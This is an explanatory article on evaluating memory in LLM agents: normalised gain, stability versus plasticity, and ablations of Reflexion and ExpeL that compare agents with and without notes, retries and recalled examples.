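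The average gain over a stream is the average stateful reward minus the average stateless reward. To combine streams that use different scales, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy, Asawa and colleagues divide this by the most the agent could have gained:

normalised gain = (stateful average − stateless average) / (maximum − stateless average)

If the fresh instance averages 0.40, the accumulated instance averages 0.55 and the maximum is 1.0, the calculation is:

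(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

The normalised gain is the agent's gain divided by the distance between its fresh score and a perfect one. An agent that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalised gain of 25%. One that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 also gains 0.15, but its normalised gain is 75% because it had only 0.20 left to gain. For the coding agent, which scored 62% against the fresh instance's 55%, the normalised gain is 7/45, or about 16%. The measure comes from education research, where the physicist Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students started with different scores.

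Asawa and colleagues also report a *normalised reward*, which has the same form as normalised gain but uses the stateless score of GPT-5.4 as the baseline for every agent, instead of the score of the agent's own fresh copy. It measures how well an agent performs compared with the others.

### What the agents gained

The simplest agents in the benchmark, labeled "full context" in the table below, keep their whole conversation history in the prompt. The notepad agents write and revise their own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. Almost every agent worked through each stream five times, and the researchers shuffled the problems within each stage where the stream's design allowed it.

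| Agent | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | 7.6 |
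| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 62.8 |

Full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, so even the best agent missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. ACE cost more than any other agent and gained 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than systems built to manage memory. The results support this for Sonnet 4.6, which gained 25.4% with its full history and 18.2% with a notepad. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full context gained almost the same amount.

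The notepad agent gained 18.2% but had a normalised reward of only 3.5%. Most of the gap between these scores comes from the cohort studies, where zero is the score for predicting the average survival rate for every group of patients. Over 20 datasets, the notepad agent's total rose from −1.58 without memory to −0.78 with it, a large improvement that still left it worse than the simple average. The GPT-5.4 baseline scored 0.99. On the other five streams, the notepad agent's normalised reward averaged about 20%, against about 29% for full context with the same model.

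A company choosing an agent should therefore look mainly at the reward, because an agent can gain a lot from experience and still do poor work. Gain is the better measure of whether the agent learned. The two measures can rank agents differently. On the codebase stream, ACE had the highest reward, but Mem0 gained almost twice as much because it started from a lower stateless score.

The averages also hide large differences between streams. In 120 hands of poker, the notepad agent won 317 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) without memory and 115 with its notes. In sales prediction, its notes helped it close 75% of the gap to a perfect forecast. The full-context agent did nearly as well there, and sales prediction accounts for almost half of its 25.4% average. These results are better evidence of which kinds of work benefit from experience than of a general ability to learn.

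The baseline also has a weakness. Asawa and colleagues ran each agent five times with memory but only once without it, because the order of the problems can't affect a stateless run. But chance can still affect the result. Without memory, GPT-5.4's poker winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds, depending on which memory system it was being compared with. Some of that range may come from differences in the scaffolds, but some is probably luck, and the published intervals include only the variation between the runs with memory.

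*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) later applied the same kind of comparison to newer models, comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with their own stateless runs. With one shared history for all the problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.043 and Opus 5 lost 0.029. When the system sorted the problems into separate histories, they gained 0.307 and 0.193 respectively. The set-up differs from that of Asawa and colleagues, so these figures don't show whether the newer models learn better than Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that a newer model won't necessarily benefit from a long, mixed history, and that the plain full-context approach isn't always best.

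*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) uses normalised gain with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) follows the benchmark's own procedure. Comparable results should therefore become available for more systems.

### Stability and plasticity

An agent can have a high gain because it adapts quickly to new conditions (*plasticity*) or because it makes good use of what it already knew (*stability*). Asawa and colleagues separate the two by when the gain occurs. Each stream has several stages, such as the database before and after the migration. On the first problem of a stage, the agent has no feedback about the new conditions and can draw only on older experience. They therefore count the gain on that problem as stability and the gain on all the other problems as plasticity.

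If f is the share of problems that come first in their stage, the formulas are:

stability = f × (average gain on first problems) / (maximum − stateless average)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on other problems) / (maximum − stateless average)

The two add up to the normalised gain. Suppose the example with 0.40, 0.55 and 1.0 comes from a stream of 20 problems in four stages of five. Four of the 20 come first in a stage, so f is 0.2. If the agent loses 0.05 on those four because it applies old lessons in the wrong place, and gains 0.20 on the other 16, the result is:

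stability = 0.2 × (−0.05) / 0.60 = −1.7%

plasticity = 0.8 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 26.7%

The sum is again 25%. A company whose tools change often would want to know about the −1.7%, which the total conceals.

In the benchmark, the notepad agent with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while full context and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed practically no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice within a stage. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in three other methods on four changing streams. The methods that adapted more also lost more of what they had learned, because rewriting one shared prompt or workspace overwrote older lessons.

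In a sales prediction example from Asawa and colleagues, an agent whose previous forecast had been too high predicted that a New York shop would sell about 230 king-size bed frames every year. A year later it decided this was too low and forecast that annual sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. It had let the latest feedback replace everything it knew about long-term demand.

The formulas separate stability from plasticity only roughly. The database stream has only two stages, and the memory is still empty at the first question of the first stage, so the stream's stability score depends on question 21 alone, the first question of the second stage. The split also depends on position within a stage and ignores the cause of a failure. In the cohort studies, an agent reached its 15th dataset, the third in its stage, with useful notes from earlier studies. It decided that the notes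 didn't apply and gave 28 groups of patients the same estimate. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure of plasticity, although it looks like a failure to use old knowledge.

### Task order, token use and scores near the maximum

Subtracting the stateless reward corrects for differences in difficulty, but the order of the problems still affects what the agent has in memory when it reaches each one. If the coding agent learns about the local database from its first bug, its note helps on every later bug that needs the tests. If that bug comes last, the note adds nothing to the measured gain, although it will be just as useful in later work. Shuffling the problems over several runs averages out the effect of order.

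Another solution is to test the memory on the same tasks at several points, so that a rise in the score can't come from easier tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does this before the first memory update and after each later decision about whether to update, and keeps a separate set of tasks for the end. A tester could give the coding agent the same 20 held-out bugs after each month of work, with its memory stores read-only during the test.

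A higher score may also require more computing. *Metis* reports that on AppWorld's official split, the agent used 112,600 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task without memory and 422,400 with ACE, which raised its score by 1.8 points. A fresh instance could have spent those extra tokens on more attempts. To find out whether the memory justifies the extra computing, the tester can give the fresh instance the same budget, as *EdgeBench* did with its restarts.

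A good memory can save tokens instead. Averages are misleading here, because an agent that solves harder tasks will use more tokens on them. *Metis* therefore compares token use on 62 tasks that the agent solved in all three conditions: without memory, with SkillX and with Metis. The agent used 85,200 tokens per task without memory and 59,600 with Metis, a saving of 30%. On the random split, building the memory took 11.8 million tokens and using it saved about 23,000 per test task, so the agent would need to do roughly 500 tasks to make up for the tokens spent on building. The break-even point in money would be different, because the two models have different prices per token.

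Normalised gain becomes unreliable when the fresh instance scores close to the maximum. If the fresh instance solves 95 of 100 bugs and the accumulated instance solves 97, the normalised gain is 2/5, or 40%. If the fresh instance solves one more, the gain drops to 25%. If it solves all 100, the denominator is zero and the gain is undefined. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) notes that the measure needs a positive denominator and a separate stateless run, and reports normalised reward instead.

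This will matter more as models improve, because memory can add less when the fresh instance is already strong. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of three models without earlier experience and improved least on average, although the pattern did not hold in every subject. The tester should publish both raw scores next to the normalised gain. If the fresh instance already solves nearly all the bugs, the tester should choose harder ones. Counting the steps saved, as the database stream does, can also show a benefit when both instances get every answer right.

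The tester should run both instances several times on the same tasks and report an interval for the difference. *Learning on the Job* does this for Claude Sonnet 5, whose average success rate rose by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 8.8 to 21.1.

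## Reflexion: removing the notes from earlier attempts

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent retries a failed task with its own notes on what went wrong. The researchers tested this method partly by letting the same agent retry without notes, which makes their study an early comparison between an agent with memory and a fresh one.

### Attempt, evaluate, reflect, retry

The method has three components. The *actor* is a language model that does the task, the *evaluator* judges the result, and the *self-reflection model* writes the notes. Nobody retrains any of them. A single task goes like this:

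1. The actor attempts the task, and the scaffold keeps a full record of what it did and saw.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator may be an answer key, a set of tests, a simple rule or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes a new note about the mistake and what to do instead.
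4. The scaffold adds the note to the memory store. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes, so that the prompt doesn't get too long.
5. The scaffold resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the notes in its prompt. This continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers before finding the mug on desk 1, where the lamp was too. It then took the mug to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. Afterward it wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. The plan to look for the lamp first might work in other rooms, but the lamp's location is useful only in this one.

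### ALFWorld with and without reflections

Shinn and colleagues tested a GPT-3 agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks of six kinds, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent had to start again if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The Reflexion agent wrote a note before restarting, while in the baseline runs the scaffold reset the environment and started a new attempt without a note.

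The baseline agent ran without the memory. Both agents had the same model, worked examples in the prompt and rule for giving up, and differed only in the text carried over from earlier attempts.

With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. Without them, it stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. Shinn and colleagues report an advantage of 22 percentage points, so the baseline solved about three quarters of the tasks. A common mistake in the baseline was that the agent acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflections got rid of almost all of these cases. They also helped when a room had too many places to search in one attempt, because the agent could use its notes to continue the search in the next one.

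### Removing reflections, tests and records separately

The second set of experiments used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one comparison, Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant text, so that it only had to reason about it. They compared an agent that could see the record of its latest attempt with one that also went through the reflection step, and the agent that reflected scored 8 points higher. This comparison is close to the raw-record control that Jarmak recommends, and the result suggests that the agent gained something by condensing its experience into a lesson.

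In these experiments, the baseline agents, which retried without any memory, never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt. Later tests with a newer model, described below, had quite different results.

For programming, the researchers took the 50 hardest problems from HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, and translated them into the language Rust. The full agent wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on any failures. The researchers then removed the tests and the reflections separately, with GPT-4 as the model:

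| | Without reflections | With reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. Tests alone didn't help, reflections alone made the agent worse, and the two together made it better. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke working code.

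Bad tests cause similar trouble. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Reflexion scored 77.1% and GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. About 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, so the agent often stopped too early. On the Python version of HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 91.0% compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

The model matters too. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, accuracy on HumanEval was 26% with or without Reflexion.

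Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes weren't helpful. They thought the task needed more varied searches than the agent would try. *Retroformer* (2023), which trains the model that writes the reflections, improved success on WebShop by only 4% with four retries.

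### What the rising curve measures

These experiments measure how much a note helps with the task that produced it, so they provide no evidence about held-out tasks. ExpeL uses Reflexion to gather experience and then tests what it learned on other tasks.

The ALFWorld curve is also cumulative. Once the agent solves a task, that task counts as solved in every later trial and the agent never attempts it again. So the curve can't fall, even if a later note would have made the agent fail a task it had already solved.

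An agent that learns nothing will produce a rising curve as well. If it has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of having solved it after k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), the agent will have solved 30% of tasks after one attempt, 66% after three and 88% after six. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the success rate levels off once the agent has solved the tasks it can, as it did for the ALFWorld baseline.

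The agent also needs a signal for when to retry. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent know when it was wrong, without revealing the correct answer. An agent answering a real user's question usually wouldn't find out that it was wrong. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) deals with this by always making five attempts, whether or not one of them is correct. A scoring model rates each attempt, and a rating below 0.3 triggers a reflection. A coding agent is in a better position, because a project's tests can often show that a fix has failed.

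### Giving the fresh instance the same number of attempts

A Reflexion agent may do better only because it gets more attempts, or uses more tokens, than the agent it is compared with. This is a serious problem for the HumanEval result, where GPT-4's 80.1% came from a single attempt at each problem. It matters less for ALFWorld, where the baseline could also retry, although writing and reading the notes still uses extra tokens.

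The fresh instance needs the same budget as the agent with notes, which is how *EdgeBench* handled its restarts. If both agents get six attempts, the difference between their scores is the effect of the notes. A stricter test gives both the same amount of money or tokens, so the fresh instance can make extra attempts with what the other agent uses for reflections.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tried this on HumanEval with GPT-4. One of their baselines simply called the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests. Another also raised the model's *temperature* setting with each retry, which makes its output more random.

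| Agent | Accuracy | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 3.90 |
| Plain retry | 92.0% | 2.51 |
| Retry with rising temperature | 93.2% | 2.45 |

The simple baselines were cheaper and at least as accurate. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether reflection helps with writing code, and said it might help with problems harder than HumanEval's.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had already found mixed results for a similar method, in which a model explains why its program failed and then repairs it. They compared repair with generating the same number of programs independently. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two first drafts and repaired each ten times, the ratio was 0.97. Writing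 more varied first drafts worked better than repeatedly repairing the same one.

The quality of the explanation also mattered a lot. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations with ones from human programmers, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. So a reflection may fail to help because the model misdiagnosed its mistake, even if it could have used a correct diagnosis. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised the pass rate of every model tested, but 85% of attempts after a reflection repeated the original kind of failure.

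Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, tested each method on the same dollar budget, using number puzzles, HumanEval and HotpotQA. Step-by-step prompting with plain retries did better than Reflexion. They expected Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget. The two methods use different prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes.

Their experiments also show how a tester could make the fresh instance look too weak by setting the temperature too low. On the number puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved more with plain retries when the temperature was higher. At a low temperature, a model with no notes is more likely to repeat its first mistake. Both copies must have the same settings, so the tester should run both at several temperatures instead of raising the temperature only for the fresh instance.

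### Repeating the Reflexion experiments with equal attempts

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini. All conditions shared the same first attempt. After a failure, the agent either always read its reflections, never read them, or read them with a set probability. In the conditions with a set probability, the agent kept writing reflections even when the scaffold withheld them, so the researchers could separate the effect of reading reflections from the effect of writing them.

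| Tasks | First attempt | All attempts, with reflections | All attempts, without reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 questions, up to 5 attempts) | 36% | 49% | 50% |
| ALFWorld (134 tasks, up to 6 attempts) | 56.7% | 76.1% | 74.6% |

On HotpotQA, the score rose by 13 points between the first attempt and the last. A before-and-after comparison would credit Reflexion with all of this. But the agent without reflections improved by 14 points, so the split is:

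49 − 36 = (49 − 50) + (50 − 36) = −1 + 14

By the same calculation, the extra attempts on ALFWorld account for 17.9 points and the reflections for 1.5, compared with the reflections' 22-point advantage in 2023. This suggests that the advantage depends heavily on the model. It doesn't prove the original result wrong, because the model was different and the agent had half as many trials.

The net differences are small, but the two agents' results differed on many individual tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them failed, and failed 13 that the other solved. Some of this is chance, but notes can also keep an agent repeating a wrong approach. In one WebShop task, the agent with reflections kept its account of the first failure and was still failing on its sixth attempt. The agent without them looked at a different product and succeeded on its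 second attempt.

Reading the reflections only some of the time may therefore be better than always reading them. When the scaffold withheld them before a quarter of the retries on average, the ALFWorld score reached 81.3%. Over all six trials, this agent averaged 7.1 points more than the one without reflections (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3).

Bai and colleagues also compared Reflexion with plain retries on three newer models. They used WebShop and MiniWoB, a set of small computer tasks such as filling in forms, and allowed six attempts at each task:

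| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion helped in four of the six cases. Its largest gain, 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano, came on WebShop, where the original agent had failed to improve. The 95% interval is 8 to 25 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion scored lower on both sets of tasks. These tests match the number of attempts and the steps allowed in each, but not the tokens, so part of the gain could still come from the extra computing reflection uses.

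The researchers' own method, VEX², uses a language model to decide how to divide the remaining attempts between following up a lesson and trying something else. It beat plain retries in all six cases and gained 8 to 17 points on WebShop.

Reflection seems to help most when a failure contains specific information about what to change. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write programs that solve large optimisation problems by breaking them into parts. Of 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with a reflection solved 94, and one fresh attempt solved 67. After ten attempts, reflection had solved 970 of all 972 cases and fresh attempts had solved 963, so on these tasks reflection mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

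But the reflecting agent could also see its previous program, so some of its advantage may have come from the code. Reflections often didn't help when the only feedback was that a solution wasn't good enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose failures mostly drew this kind of feedback, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflections and 76 without.

### When the model trains with reflections

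In the experiments so far, the model's weights stay the same and only the notes differ. Some newer methods use reflections while training the model, so their ablations measure something different.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, present one such method, called LaMer. During training, a small model (Qwen3-4B) gets three attempts at each task and writes a reflection after a failure. The training rewards it for success in later attempts as well as the current one, so it can learn to explore first and use what it finds. The researchers trained three versions, which carried different information from one attempt to the next. The table shows their success rates within three attempts:

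| What the agent carries over | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the version with only reflections beat the version with only records by 21.6 points. Adding the records to the reflections didn't help on any of the three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give the model shorter and clearer guidance.

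Before training, reflections made little difference to the same model. With three attempts at Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of the puzzles with Reflexion and 12.9% with ordinary prompting. The model apparently had to learn how to write useful reflections, or how to use them.

The 21.6-point difference is between two models with different weights, because they were trained under different conditions. To measure what the notes add to the trained agent, a tester would take the model trained with reflections and withhold them during the test. That model might score above 34.8% if training had also made it better at solving the puzzles unaided, or below if it had come to rely on its notes.

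*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the need for notes after training. The model attempts a task, reflects and tries again. Reflections that lead to success go into a memory that can inform reflections on later tasks. The researchers also train the model to reproduce its successful second attempts without seeing the reflection, so wiping the memory after training would not affect its score.

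Shi and colleagues tested the memory by training a version of the system that still reflected between its two attempts but didn't save the reflections for later tasks. Across two models and three kinds of task, the full system did better in three cases and equally well in two. In the remaining case, Olmo3-7B on Sokoban, the version without memory scored 0.24 and the full system 0.20. The researchers suggest that a model that reflects poorly may save mistaken lessons early in training and then have trouble recovering from them.

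Removing the reflections lowered the score more than removing the saved memory did. With Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.59 when the model saw only the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but it stayed at 0.87 without the saved memory. In that case, most of the benefit came from reflecting between two attempts at the same task, as in the original Reflexion, and none came from keeping the reflections for later.

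Even in training, reflecting repeatedly on the same attempt can help less than reflecting once. *R³L* (2026) trained a small model with eight attempts per task and varied how many of them were retries. On ALFWorld, the model scored 0.807 with no retries and 0.928 with four first attempts and one retry of each, but 0.913 with two retries in a row and 0.896 with four. Longer chains of retries leave room for fewer different first attempts, the same trade-off Olausson and colleagues found when GPT-4 repaired its own code.

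## ExpeL: removing insights and recalled examples separately

Unlike a Reflexion agent, which uses its notes to retry the same task, an ExpeL agent applies what it learned to new tasks. It stores general insights, along with records of its successful attempts that it can recall as examples. Zhao and colleagues tested the agent with both kinds of memory, with each one alone, and with neither. Comparing the four results shows what each kind adds and whether their benefits overlap.

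### Practise, draw lessons, take the test

Zhao and colleagues compare their agent to a student who works through practice problems and then has one attempt at the exam. It works in three stages:

1. *Gathering.* The agent attempts each training task and may retry it up to three times, with a reflection after each failure. The scaffold saves every attempt, whether it failed or succeeded.
2. *Extracting insights.* A stronger model, GPT-4, reads the saved attempts and maintains a list of insights. It compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for good habits in a batch of successes at different tasks. Each time, it can add an insight, edit one, upvote one or downvote one.
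3. *Solving new tasks.* The agent gets one attempt at each. Its prompt contains the whole list of insights and the past successes on the most similar tasks, six of them for HotpotQA and two for ALFWorld.

The votes protect the list from bad lessons, since even a successful attempt may have been clumsy. A new insight starts with a score of 2. An upvote or an edit adds 1, a downvote subtracts 1, and the scaffold deletes any insight that reaches 0.

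One ALFWorld insight was that the agent should consider where people normally use an item, and that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a drawer. In one test task, an agent without the stores searched countertops, cabinets and drawers for a pan and failed. The ExpeL agent tried the stove burners first and found the pan on the second one. The insight is partly general advice and partly a fact about these simulated kitchens, so it would help less in a different world.

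### Four versions of the agent

All four versions of the agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo to act, with the temperature at zero. Zhao and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions and 134 ALFWorld tasks. They trained the agent on one half of each set, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves, so every test task was held out from training. They call this four-fold validation, although swapping two halves gives only two folds.

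The version with neither insights nor recalled examples is ReAct, an agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions. Its prompt contains a few fixed examples written by people, which ExpeL replaces with recalled successes. The recalled examples therefore show a gain only if they help more than the human-written ones.

| Stores in the prompt | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 40% |
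| Insights only | 36% | 50% |
| Recalled examples only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

On HotpotQA, the insights alone add 8 points and the recalled examples alone add 3. Together they add 11, the sum of the separate gains. On ALFWorld, the insights alone add 10 points and the examples alone add 15, but together they add 19, less than the sum of 25.

Zhao and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why insights do better on HotpotQA and recalled examples do better on ALFWorld. HotpotQA questions vary a lot, and general advice about searching Wikipedia applies to most of them. ALFWorld accepts only certain commands in a certain order, and a recalled success shows the agent what they are.

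A single number, which statisticians call the *interaction*, shows how far the two stores overlap:

interaction = both − insights only − recalled examples only + neither

HotpotQA: 39 − 36 − 31 + 28 = 0

ALFWorld: 59 − 50 − 55 + 40 = −6

If the interaction is zero, each store adds the same amount whether or not the agent has the other. A negative interaction means the stores overlap, and a positive one means each adds more when the agent also has the other.

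Having both stores beat having either one on both benchmarks, which is a good reason to keep both. Zhao and colleagues call the stores synergistic, but synergy usually means that the gain from both together exceeds the sum of their separate gains, and neither of these results shows that. The only evidence of synergy is the average reward on WebShop, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the purchase matched the request. It was 0.665 with neither store, 0.675 with insights alone, 0.670 with recalled examples alone and 0.701 with both. The gain from both was 0.021 more than the sum of the separate gains, which is a small effect.

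An interaction is also harder to measure than an ordinary gain, because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. On HotpotQA, the standard errors were 1.4 points with neither store and 1.7 with both. If all four scores had independent errors with a standard error of about 1.5 points, the standard error of the interaction would be √(4 × 1.5²) = 3 points, so the measured interaction of exactly zero is partly luck. On ALFWorld, the interaction of −6 points amounts to eight tasks.

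### Why removing one store can misstate its share

Many ablations only remove one component at a time from the full agent. If Zhao and colleagues had done that on ALFWorld, they would have seen a loss of 4 points without the insights (59 − 55) and 9 without the recalled examples (59 − 50). Those losses add up to 13 points, but removing both stores lowers the score by 19. The single removals miss the other 6 points because the remaining store makes up for them.

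Adding one store at a time to an agent with neither gives the opposite error, since the separate gains of 10 and 15 points add up to more than the 19 points gained from both together. The insights add 4 points if the agent already has the examples and 10 if it doesn't. A company that wants to delete the insights and keep the examples should therefore expect to lose about 4 points, while a company whose agent has no stored experience could expect to gain about 10 from adding insights.

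Someone who needs a single share for each store can average the two answers:

insights: (10 + 4) / 2 = 7

recalled examples: (15 + 9) / 2 = 12

These do add up to 19. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and use it to divide a joint result fairly among the people who produced it. It requires a run for every combination of stores, so two stores need four runs, three need eight and four need sixteen.

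The ALFWorld total also hides very different results for its six kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Neither | Insights only | Recalled examples only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 50% | 61% | 73% | 83% | −1 |
| Clean an object | 61% | 87% | 74% | 74% | −26 |
| Heat an object | 13% | 12% | 43% | 43% | +1 |
| Cool an object | 71% | 76% | 71% | 67% | −9 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 0% | 0% | 17% | 39% | +22 |
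| Put two objects somewhere | 0% | 29% | 29% | 29% | −29 |

On tasks with two objects to put away, either store alone raised the success rate from 0% to 29%, and having both raised it no further. Removing one store at a time would therefore leave the rate at 29% and make each store seem to have no effect, as with the coding agent's note and script for starting the database.

The lamp tasks show the opposite. Insights alone didn't help, but they more than doubled the success rate of an agent that also had recalled examples. In one of these tasks, the agent without stores found a mug and then tried to examine it, open it and lift it, but never picked it up. One of the insights is to physically interact with an item that needs examining. That advice may not be much use until the agent has seen a successful attempt, in which it takes the object and then switches on the lamp.

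For cleaning tasks, the agent did worse with both stores than with insights alone. There are only about 22 tasks of each kind on average, so one task changes the score by 4 or 5 points, and the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Still, differences as large as −29 and +22 points suggest that how much each store contributes varies with the kind of task, even within one benchmark.

### Random examples and hand-written insights

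Recalled examples might help an agent just because they show its own successes, even if those don't resemble the current task. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the most similar successes on ALFWorld with randomly chosen ones. The agent scored 42.5%, against 59% for the full agent and 40% for ReAct, so most of the benefit came from recalling successes similar to the current task. If the agent with random examples kept its insights, as the comparison with the full agent implies, it did worse than the agent with insights and fixed human-written examples, which scored 50%.

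A third method chose examples by their similarity to the agent's latest reasoning step instead of to the task. It scored 48.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent became less stable because the examples in its prompt kept changing during the task.

Prompt length can't explain the benefit of recalled examples on ALFWorld either, because the agent used about 2,190 tokens per attempt with recalled examples and 2,050 without any stores. The difference is much larger on HotpotQA, where the insights-only agent used about 3,530 tokens and ReAct used 1,320. ExpeL didn't test filler text in place of the insights, so we can't rule out that some of the 8-point gain came from the longer prompt.

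The nearest thing to a filler control is a set of hand-written insights. The researchers studied the agent's mistakes and wrote ten rules, such as not repeating an earlier search and not finishing without an answer. An agent with these rules scored 32% on HotpotQA, compared with 39% for the agent with insights from GPT-4. Both were versions of the full agent, so the right baseline is probably the 31% for recalled examples alone. On that basis, the human rules added 1 point and GPT-4's insights added 8, so relevant advice in the prompt was not enough by itself to produce the larger gain.

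### How much of the gain came from GPT-4

GPT-3.5 Turbo did the tasks, but GPT-4 wrote the insights. When GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the insights, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 32%. A tester who compared the ExpeL agent with a fresh instance would attribute the whole 11-point gain to learning from experience, although 7 of those points depended on a better model interpreting that experience.

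Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could have written good advice without the experience. They had the agent draw insights only from the human-written examples already in its prompt, and it did no better than ReAct. The agent improved when it practised on the training tasks without retries, and improved more when it practised with them, probably because the retries produced pairs of failures and successes to compare. So the gain on HotpotQA required both the practice and a capable model to learn from it.

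When the researchers also gave GPT-4 the reflections that the agent had written during practice, the score dropped to 29%. They suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations, which GPT-4 then turned into bad insights. A wrong explanation can do more harm in ExpeL than in Reflexion, because ExpeL applies its insights to every task, while Reflexion uses a reflection only to retry the same task.

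The coding agent's tester should therefore record which model wrote the notes. If the company used an expensive model to summarise three months of work and a cheap one to do the work, part of the 7-point gain may come from the expensive model. To check, the tester could have the cheap model summarise the same records and run the comparison again.

The scoring may also overstate how useful one of the insights would be to a real user. The insight was that if several searches failed, the answer might be in what the agent had already read. One question asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939. ReAct replied that no information was available. The ExpeL agent went back to its first search result, assumed that the player described there was the right one, and correctly answered the Oklahoma Sooners. HotpotQA scores a wrong guess the same as an admission of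 ignorance, so learning to guess can only raise the score.

### What happens when both agents may retry

ExpeL had already used retries during training, so it's fair to ask what its stores are worth against an agent that can retry during the test. On ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues let each version retry its failed tasks up to three times with Reflexion:

| Agent | First attempt | After three retries |
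|---|---|---|
| Neither store | 40.3% | 54.4% |
| Recalled examples only | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Both stores | 59.0% | 64.2% |

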